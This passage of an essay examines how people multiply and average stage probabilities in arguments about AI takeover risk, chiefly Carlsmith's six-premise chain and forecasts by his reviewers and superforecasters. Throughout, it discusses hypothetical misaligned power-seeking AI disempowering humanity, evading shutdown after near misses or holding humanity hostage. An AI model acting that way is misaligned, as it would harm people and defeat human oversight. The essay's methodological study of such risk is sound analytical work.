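| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
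| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Average | 62.2% | 68.5% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 84.9% | 10.6% |

The average of the ten products is 10.6%. Multiplying the six stage averages from the same answers gives 5.6%, about half as much.

The 5.6% is also the average of every chain built by taking each stage from any of the ten people. Only ten of these million (10<sup>6</sup>) chains are somebody's actual view. A reader who thinks each of the ten people is equally likely to be right about the whole argument should believe the 10.6% instead.

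How much the mixing matters depends on where the chain is cut. Averaging within larger blocks, and then multiplying the blocks, gives results in between:

| What the reader averages across the ten people | Result |
|---|---|
| Each of the six stages | 5.6% |
| The first three stages together, and the last three together | 7.0% |
| The first five stages together (disempowerment by 2070), and the last stage | 9.6% |
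| Each person's whole product | 10.6% |

With only one cut, just before the last stage, the covariance is 1 percentage point. Estimates of the chance of disempowerment range from nearly 0% to 44%, but nine of the ten people put the chance that it would be a catastrophe between 70% and 98%, and the tenth, Aschenbrenner, put it at 50%. The highest answer for this last stage is only about twice the lowest, so it matters less whose answer a reader uses.

 

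People who give one of the earlier stages a high probability tend to give others a high probability too. Across these ten people, 12 of the 15 pairs of stages are positively correlated. The strongest correlation is between alignment being hard and AIs going on to disempower humanity, at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Thorstad's very low estimates for both contribute to that, but the correlation is still 0.87 without him.

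Another published check of the reviewers' numbers also found mostly positive correlations. Its author suggested that a few general attitudes each affect several answers. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability may think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned AI will gain power quickly. Someone who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution may expect companies both to build the systems and to deploy them recklessly. The author calculated the probability of getting so many positive correlations by chance, but told readers to put almost no trust in the result because the correlations aren't independent. The check left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in numbers for stages that another reviewer, Nate Soares, had merged.

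Ten people are a small sample, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, account for much of the gap. Without them, the average of people's own products is 4.0% and the product of the stage averages is 3.0%.

### Swapping halves with the superforecasters

The covariance can also be negative. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, recruited the panel that reviewed Carlsmith's argument. The project began in 2022, and Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for it. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. The panel's figures are the medians of their final forecasts.

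| Premise | Carlsmith | Panel median |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment hard | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The panel is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Suppose a reader trusts superforecasters on technology and business, and Carlsmith on what misaligned AIs would do. The first half of the chain is then 41.8% and the second half 24.7%:

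0.418 × 0.247 = 0.103, or 10.3%

A reader with the opposite preferences gets

0.208 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Carlsmith's total is 5.1% and the panel's is 1%. One mixed product is twice Carlsmith's total and the other is a tenth of the panel's, so neither is close to what Carlsmith or the panel estimated.

If one source is higher on the first half and the other is higher on the second, the mixed products always fall outside the range of the two sources' own totals. One mixed product combines the two high numbers and the other combines the two low ones, as with Maria's and Tom's trains. If one source is higher on both halves, the mixed products fall between the two totals. For example, Lifland's first half with Garfinkel's second gives 4.9%, and the reverse gives 2.5%, while Lifland's own total is 30% and Garfinkel's is 0.4%.

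The panel's high early numbers may explain its low later ones. A forecaster who says alignment is hard in 58% of cases is probably including some milder cases than one who says 40%. Misaligned AIs in those milder cases would presumably do less damage, which lowers the average for the next stage. Carlsmith's 65% for that stage applies to the 40% of cases he had in mind. Multiplying it by the panel's 58% assumes the additional cases are just as dangerous.

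### Multiplying and dividing medians

Multiplying the panel's six medians gives 0.2%, but the panel's median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. Because both figures come from the same panel, a reader could easily mistake the 0.2% for the panel's view.

A median is the middle answer, and the person with the middle answer can be different at every stage. Suppose three forecasters give 90%, 20% and 20% for one stage, and 20%, 90% and 20% for the next. Multiplying each forecaster's own two answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying the two medians gives 4%.

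Multiplying the medians can also give too high an answer. If three people give 90%, 10% and 50% for the first stage and 10%, 90% and 50% for the second, their products are 9%, 9% and 25%. The median product is 9%, but multiplying the two medians gives 25%. The same happens with Carlsmith's reviewers. Multiplying the stage medians for the ten people in the table gives 8.9%, about double their median product of 4.3%.

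No simple correction converts the product of the medians into the median product, because two groups with the same median at every stage can have different median products. The panel's gap could also arise because its members didn't multiply to reach their overall answers. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the medians alone.

Dividing medians causes the same problem. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead within five years) and AI extinction (a population below 5,000). Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. A reader who wants the chance of extinction given a catastrophe might therefore divide one median by the other:

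| Group, forecasts for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, top fifth | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| Domain experts, top fifth | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

The top fifth are the forecasters who best predicted what other participants would say. The tournament rewarded this skill because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100. The group consists of only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts.

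The experts' 25% isn't evidence for Greenblatt's chance of extinction after a takeover, even though the two figures are equal. A catastrophe that kills 10% of people needn't involve a takeover, and extinction that took a century might never meet the five-year condition for a catastrophe. The experts' figure is also a ratio of two medians, which may not describe any expert's beliefs. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 20%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 1%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 0.9/2, or 45%. But the forecasters' own chances of extinction given a catastrophe are 90%, 1% and 5%, with a median of 5%.

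It also matters whether the same people answered both questions. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The 78 who answered had a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that condition, compared with 0.38% for all 88 in the tournament. Dividing each median by 1%, as if AGI were the only route to extinction, would suggest a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 with the first figure and 38% with the second. Neither is a sound estimate, because the forecasts of extinction caused by AI also cover AI that doesn't count as AGI, and AGI that arrives after 2070.

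### From 18.7% to 1.6%

One well-known estimate uses mixed chains deliberately. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Its questions adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that someone invents AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline and adding a stage to exclude cases where people deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic.

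The average answers for the six stages ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. The author thought these averages hid too much disagreement, so treated all the answers for each stage as a distribution of possible values, following a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer picked one answer at random for each stage, multiplied the six and repeated this 5,000 times. It picked each answer independently, so a single product could combine answers from six different people.

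About half of the simulated chains came out below 3%, and around 5% came out at 50% or more. According to the author, this happens because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four stages at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1%, and even a final stage at 100% can't raise that.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the author converted each chain's probability into odds (80% is 4 to 1), averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same chains was 9.65%. In the forum discussion, the author also gave both averages for the respondents' own products, which makes it possible to separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of choosing an average:

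| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Stages picked from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing stages from different people cuts the ordinary average by nearly half, much as it did with Carlsmith's reviewers. It has a smaller effect on the geometric mean, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on who supplied each part. The two geometric figures still differ because odds aren't quite the same as probabilities and some respondents skipped questions. Most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average.

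The 9.65% could have been calculated without the simulation. One reader pointed out that, with enough independent picks, the ordinary average of the simulated results must approach the product of the ordinary averages for each stage. The author calculated that product and got 9.74%, attributing the small difference to missing answers.

Another commenter objected to picking each stage's estimate independently, using two invented forecasters as an example. Aida gives every stage 10%, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives every stage 99%, for a total of 94%. The average of their totals is 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%. Picking independently treats each forecaster as right about some stages and wrong about others, when it is more likely that one of them has a better overall picture of AI. Multiplying their stage averages of 54.5% gives 2.6%, so mixing alone accounts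 for most of the drop from 47%.

The author called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would predict, but mostly within one stage, and dropping or merging stages still left many low-risk chains. The author accepted that correlation might be lowering the result by about half. For Aida and Bjorn, the author preferred 0.4% to the average of 47%, because the average barely changes whether Aida says one in a million or 1%.

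That preference is hard to defend for someone who has to act on the number. Suppose you win only if a fair coin and a biased coin both land heads, and the biased coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is 1% or 49%, depending on the bias, and because you don't know which, your overall chance is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% would turn it down.

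The 1.6% also conflicts with the distribution it is supposed to summarise. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that alone makes the total risk at least 2.5%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord didn't have this problem because they were asking how likely the universe is to be empty, which can't be inferred from the average number of alien civilisations. An average of five billion is compatible with a 50% chance that there are none. In the AI essay, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, and its ordinary average is the probability of catastrophe.

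The author chose geometric averaging partly because it has better support as a way to combine several people's forecasts of one event. But most of the 5,000 chains aren't anyone's forecast. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when the author removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

### Averaging before or after conditioning

Maria and Tom show why stage averages don't fit together. Maria gives a 30% chance of a late train and a 50% chance of missing the bus if it is late. Tom gives 10% and 80%. Their average chance of a late train is 20%, and the average of their joint probabilities, 15% and 8%, is 11.5%. The conditional probability that fits those two averages is

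11.5 / 20 = 57.5%

The plain average of their conditional probabilities is 65%. Pettigrew credits Norman Dalkey with the general result that averaging people's probabilities and then conditioning on evidence usually gives a different answer from conditioning first and then averaging.

The 57.5% is lower because Maria thought a late train three times as likely as Tom did. If the train is late, that counts in her favour, and her share of the weight rises from a half to three quarters. In general, with w for each person's original weight,

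pooled P(B|A) = Σ w × P(A) × P(B|A) / Σ w × P(A)

where each term in the sums uses one person's probabilities. Applying this to Carlsmith's reviewers changes nearly every stage:

| Premise | Plain average | Average weighted by the chance each person gives to reaching this stage |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Strong incentives | 68.5% | 65.8% |
| Alignment hard | 51.0% | 58.8% |
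| Over $1 trillion of damage | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Disempowerment | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Catastrophe | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| Product | 5.6% | 10.6% |

By the last stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have about two thirds of the weight, because they gave disempowerment by far the highest probabilities. This weighting is reasonable if people who correctly expect disempowerment also tend to understand what comes after it. It is less reasonable for the last premise, which is largely about ethics. A reader might prefer a philosopher's answer there, even if that philosopher thinks disempowerment is very unlikely.

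The problem disappears when everyone gives the first event the same probability. If Maria and Tom both gave 20% for a late train, each would keep half the weight, and the pooled conditional probability would be the plain average. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that, under suitable assumptions, linear averaging is the only pooling method that gives the same result in all such cases whether people update before or after pooling.

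Averaging can also make unrelated events look related. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to each of two events, another gives 20% to each, and both consider the events independent. The probability that both events happen is 64% for the first forecaster and 4% for the second, which averages 34%. The average for each event is 50%, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 50% × 50%, or 25%. The averaged forecast is higher because the first event happening is evidence that the forecaster who gave 80% is right, which makes the second event more likely.

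Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report that geometric pooling and a related method based on multiplication, like ordinary averaging, can fail to preserve independence unless they copy one person. They doubt that a pooling method should always preserve it, since people may consider two events independent by accident rather than because they understand the causes.

Geometric pooling does give the same answer whether you condition before or after pooling. It takes a geometric average of people's probabilities for each complete outcome and rescales the results to sum to 100%. For Maria and Tom, the outcomes are a late train with a missed bus, a late train with a caught bus, and a punctual train. Pooling these gives a 17.2% chance of a late train and a 66.7% chance of missing the bus if the train is late. Conditioning first and then pooling also gives 66.7%.

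But the chance of a late train now depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Pooling only "late" and "punctual" gives 17.9% instead of 17.2%, even though nobody's opinion about the train has changed. Ordinary averaging gives 20% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can have both properties: giving the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after new evidence is taken into account, and giving the same result whether they are pooled before or after outcomes are merged.

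Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, consider these inconsistencies unimportant, because a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. That defence works for a report that summarises a panel's opinions, but not for a reader who multiplies pooled stages to decide how worried to be about AI, because that reader is an individual and needs the numbers to be consistent.

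## Evidence that long chains come out too low

A long chain can be biased even when one person supplies every number. Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to make the event look much less likely than it is. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy and gave three reasons why it happens.

The most important is that people don't update enough. If the earlier stages seemed unlikely, their happening would be evidence that the forecaster had misjudged the situation. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than actually being surprised. People also forget that an event can happen by a route that skips some of the stages, which the product leaves out. And they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who says 80% because 95% would sound overconfident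 lowers the product a little at every stage, and the effect builds up:

| Probability given to every stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |

Six equally likely stages give an even chance overall if each has a probability of 89%, while ten stages require 93% each. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

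One commenter said that people are more often overconfident than underconfident, and saw no evidence that this fallacy was common. Another answered that the fallacy produces overconfidence, because cautious estimates for the stages multiply to a very confident estimate for the whole. Both could be right about how people behave, but neither offered data.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, and gave each of them 50%:

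0.5<sup>6</sup> = 1/64 = 1.6%

By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's chain implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, which were collecting enough delegates and winning at the convention. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky pointed out that this implied about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, and that anyone who gave those numbers without a market to support them would have sounded overconfident. Trump won the nomination.

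A made-up model shows how much a failure to update can matter. Suppose Trump is equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage with 80% probability, or a weak one, who passes each with 20%. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But a candidate who passes it is probably a strong one, so his chance rises to 68% at the second stage, 76% at the third and about 80% by the fifth. The chance that he passes all six is

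0.5 × 0.8<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.2<sup>6</sup> = 0.131, or 13.1%

This is about eight times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% throughout. It also happens to be close to the 10–12% that Silver later thought he should have started from, according to Wang (2016) in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A forecaster who gives many candidates a 2% chance should expect one in fifty of them to win, and Yudkowsky picked this forecast after it had started to go wrong. Morris (2016), reporting on Silver's account of the failure, notes that Silver had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. A pessimistic chain for either of them would have looked accurate afterwards, because neither won the nomination.

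The gap between 25% and 74% also overstates the error in the last two stages. The market price reflected everything that had happened by March, including how convincingly Trump was winning. Silver's figures should have been an average over all the ways Trump could have got that far, including barely surviving the earlier stages. Even with 74% in place of 25%, the chain gives only 0.0625 × 0.74 = 4.6%, so most of the pessimism came from the first four stages.

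It is also unclear whether multiplying was the main mistake. Silver said he hadn't built a real statistical model, and Wang agreed. Wang also thought the data had pointed clearly to Trump for a long time. Someone who ignored the polls could have reached 2% without listing any stages.

### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a chain the blogger Jeff Kaufman used to estimate the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that future technology can revive them.

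Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that people can mislead themselves with long chains, but said he had estimated each stage assuming that nothing had gone wrong earlier, and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a society able to try it would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one serious route to revival and put the main alternative, physically repairing the body, below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, a flaw he later fixed. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

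A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could condition properly on about 30 ways to fail. Kaufman's numbers gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would change nearly all the later probabilities. The argument seems right, although it doesn't show how far off his total was.

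Kaufman also thought two cases were too few to show whether the method generally helps or hurts. His example of success was the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people complete each step on the way to a purchase. He said these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business, unlike someone estimating the risk of AI takeover, can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so the rates it measures are already conditional on the earlier steps.

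Better evidence for the method comes from forecasters who use it and track their accuracy. One commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. In a separate discussion of Carlsmith's report, another forecaster defended the practice but thought their own longest chain had four steps.

Some critics object mainly to the name. One LessWrong commenter coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the idea that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so a product can be wrong only if a stage probability is wrong or if the event can happen without every stage. Dismissing a six-stage argument as a known fallacy is easier than identifying which of its six probabilities should be higher, and the same commenter thought readers had focused on the name and stopped looking for the actual mistake.

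The commenter also gave an example in which the right update is less obvious. Suppose an AI company notices and fixes three problems in a row. It has only ever fixed problems after they appeared, so it is less likely to prevent one that must not happen even once, even though its record might look like a reason for confidence about the fourth. A forecaster therefore has to work out whether passing earlier stages is good or bad news about later ones.

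### Soares and Lifland against Carlsmith's chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applied Yudkowsky's criticism to AI. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. That gives 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in his appendix. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format of the argument.

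The three-premise version allows a partial test. If Carlsmith had been staying near 50% out of caution, halving the number of premises should have made his total about eight times as high. Instead it stayed at about 5%, because the geometric mean of his stage probabilities fell from 61% to 36%. This is only weak evidence against Soares's diagnosis, since Carlsmith presumably knew the longer version's total when he chose numbers for the shorter one.

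Soares tried both versions. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower answer, then assigned them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

The longer chain lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, which is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith. On the three-premise version, his overall estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His probabilities are 1.3 times Carlsmith's on when the technology arrives, 2.7 times on the difficulty of alignment, and nearly 5 times on whether misaligned systems would then cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith expected something like this, saying in a forum discussion that he doubted many of his critics would accept his premises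 and probabilities and object only to multiplying them.

Soares's deeper complaint was about which outcome has to pass all the tests. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. The appendix also states the premises in positive form, as things that might go well, but only one of them has to go well. Soares suggested trying a chain in which survival is the outcome that needs everything:

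- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare
- alignment turns out to be fairly easy
- AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently

A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. (Soares said these weren't his own numbers.)

Someone who answered 50% to every question in both chains would get 1.6% for catastrophe and 12.5% for survival. Neither product includes the remaining 86%, the futures where at least one of Carlsmith's premises and at least one of Soares's conditions fail. Carlsmith's chain counts nearly all of that 86% as survival, while Soares's counts all of it as catastrophe. If each chain's premises guarantee its outcome, both products are lower bounds, and the forecaster still has to decide how likely each outcome is in those remaining futures.

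Carlsmith found the survival chain helpful but didn't accept that all three conditions were necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If, for illustration, humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 46%, about twice the 22.5% from multiplying the three probabilities.

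Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, made a similar objection using the idea of a "win condition", a position from which a board game player can be confident of winning. Lifland thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely and stays that way. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would disempower everyone, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of never deploying a dangerous system (made-up numbers), the chance that none of them ever did would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

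Carlsmith answered that a good future also depends on matters outside his report, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that safety requires a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that the report could have emphasised this more. Lifland's six stages multiply to 30%, but he put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%, so routes outside the chain make up between a seventh and a quarter of his total.

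Carlsmith's more general reply to Soares was that some arguments need many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying is the right way to see how unlikely that is. Other arguments need fewer independent things than they seem to, because one underlying fact explains several stages. Carlsmith would make that fact a separate premise. For Trump, it might be that he was a very effective campaigner, which the made-up model represents with its strong and weak candidates.

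For AI, Carlsmith's candidates were a sudden and concentrated jump in capabilities, a generally incompetent response from society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. The last is unusual because it concerns whom to trust. Carlsmith saw little connection in the world itself between how hard alignment is and when advanced AI arrives, but someone who sees one of a pessimist's predictions come true has some reason to trust the others.

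The person who published the check of correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers thinks long chains come out too low mainly because forecasters don't allow for how being wrong about early stages should change their later estimates. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even without learning anything about Boeing. Likewise, someone who thought the early stages of a takeover were unlikely, and then saw them happen, should defer more to the people who had predicted them. Forecasters find this hard to allow for in advance, because they have to trust a view they don't yet find convincing. The same person had often heard that chains are systematically too low in practice, but hadn't seen good evidence for it.

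### Comparing products with direct estimates

One way to look for the bias is to ask people for an overall probability as well as a probability for each stage. If chains push answers down, the overall estimates should tend to be higher than the products of the stage probabilities.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case among Carlsmith's reviewers. His six stages multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall probability of doom by 2070. To reach 65% with his 77% for the first stage, the other five would have to multiply to 84% instead of 57%, an average of about 97% each. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he should defer at least a little to people more pessimistic than himself. Some of his 65% may come from routes outside the six premises, so the whole gap can't be attributed to stage probabilities that are too low.

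Soares also gave a total above his product. The other reviewers who gave enough numbers to compare stated totals equal to their products or within a percentage point of them. They probably got those totals by multiplying, so the agreement isn't reassuring. Replacing the ten complete products with stated totals raises their average from 10.6% to 12.7%, and Kokotajlo's total accounts for nearly all of the increase.

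Good Judgment explained the worry about multiple stages to the superforecasters who reviewed the same report. It then asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. Their individual answers from September 2022 show how often their totals differed from the product.

Seventeen of the 21 gave one set of six stage probabilities and a single figure for the total. In 13 cases, the total matches the product apart from small rounding differences. The other four are:

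| Product of the six stages | Stated total |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four totals are higher than the product, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the two largest gaps may come from a misunderstanding. Both forecasters gave a total that exactly matches their number for the disempowerment stage, so they may have repeated that number without multiplying by the earlier stages. Without those two, one total is somewhat higher than the product and one is somewhat lower.

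A direct estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than a product. Even if everyone's direct estimate had been twice the product of their chain, that would show only that the two methods disagree. To find out which was more accurate, we would have to compare both with what actually happened.

### A ten-stage forecast for 2043

Some later forecasters have used even longer chains. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities:

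| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for it | 60% |
| AIs can learn new work faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
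| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

By late 2026, the first estimate looks too low, because AI agents have improved a great deal since 2023 and AI systems have made major breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. The estimates for learning speed and running costs probably need raising too, but they are harder to check because the forecast covers nearly all jobs, not just those where AI is already strong. If all three software and cost stages were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 10.4%, the highest it could go without changing the other seven estimates.

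Five of those seven are about avoiding disasters and delays. They multiply to 38%, so the forecast implies a 62% chance that at least one such event derails progress. Regulators have begun to intervene. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, but neither that nor anything else on the list has stopped AI development. If the risk of derailment were constant over the period, reaching the end of 2026 without derailment would raise the 38% to about 45%.

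The speed of progress should affect these stages too, because wars and depressions can prevent transformative AI only if they come before it does. If the technology were on course to arrive about halfway through the period, only half of the risk would apply, and the chance of avoiding every derailment would be about 61%. The later numbers therefore depend on how early the software stages are assumed to succeed. This suggests that the chain gave too little weight to the possibility that several things go quickly at once, although it doesn't prove that 0.4% was wrong, as the deadline is still many years away.

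A LessWrong commenter used this forecast to argue that any chain of six or more stages is almost certain to be far too low. The commenter supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest, as conditioning gets harder. These multiply to 8%, so the commenter concluded that the forecaster has a more than 90% chance of severely underestimating the total. But if the argument were right, its own 8% would almost certainly be far too low, because it also comes from multiplying six stages. The argument also wrongly assumes that one underestimated stage makes the whole product too low, when an overestimate at another stage can cancel it out.

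### From 2.6% to 17.42%

The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reached a low number with five stages, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents. He then gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods also fail, a 40% chance that no near miss persuades people to shut the AIs down, and an 80% chance that the AIs could then kill or disempower everyone:

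0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026, or 2.6%

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that at each stage he had assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and the next one still had a reasonable chance of working. He thought this made his chain different from Silver's, because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest. He added that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply.

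*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), a reply by an alignment researcher who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argues that saying "this is conditional" isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to the "outside view" on each step, meaning roughly that an uncertain step deserves a moderate probability. The reply applies the same reasoning to survival. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, its chance of surviving all of them is only 37%. Few people who consider 99% a modest guess for any one year would accept a 63% chance of doom just because someone had divided the century into years.

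Updating might matter in his middle stages. He gives alignment a 70% chance of success by default and, if that fails, another 70% chance by other methods. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected. As an illustration, lowering the second 70% to 50% and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40% would make the total 6.5%. The stages are also hard to separate. He described the default method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers. The reply first took this literally, but he had meant ordinary alignment methods more generally. The broader the default category is, the less it leaves for other methods, and the harder it is to justify giving them 70%.

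The reply also lists routes that the chain omits, such as one power-seeking AI holding humanity hostage while most others are aligned, or humans gradually losing out in competition with AIs. It includes human misuse too, though that wouldn't count as an AI takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated misuse separately at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment.

Long chains don't always give low totals. In 2026 a forecaster on the EA Forum worked through eleven possible reasons not to expect doom, from a list compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira. The forecaster rejected several outright and arrived at a total of 42.22%. Eleven equal stages would need about 92% each to produce that total, so the forecaster was evidently willing to use high numbers.

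The same forecaster had published an overall estimate of 3.38% a year earlier. The new one was 17.42%, but most of the increase didn't come from the stages, whose total had only risen from 37.5% to 42.22%. In the earlier article, they had cut the 37.5% to less than a tenth of its size to allow for outside considerations, such as the many failed predictions of the end of the world. They now considered most of those adjustments mistaken, and took a weighted average of their own number and the superforecasters' median of 0.88%:

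0.40 × 42.22% + 0.60 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The new method would have given 15.5% when applied to the old 37.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the change in method and only 2 from new views about the stages. The average also mixes definitions, because the superforecasters' 0.88% covers any event that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, not just doom from AI.

### Borrowed stages

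A person who estimates every stage of a chain may update too little from one stage to the next, but they at least start from the beliefs that produced their earlier estimates. Someone else who estimates the next stage updates from their own beliefs, and may have had no reason to consider the first person's.

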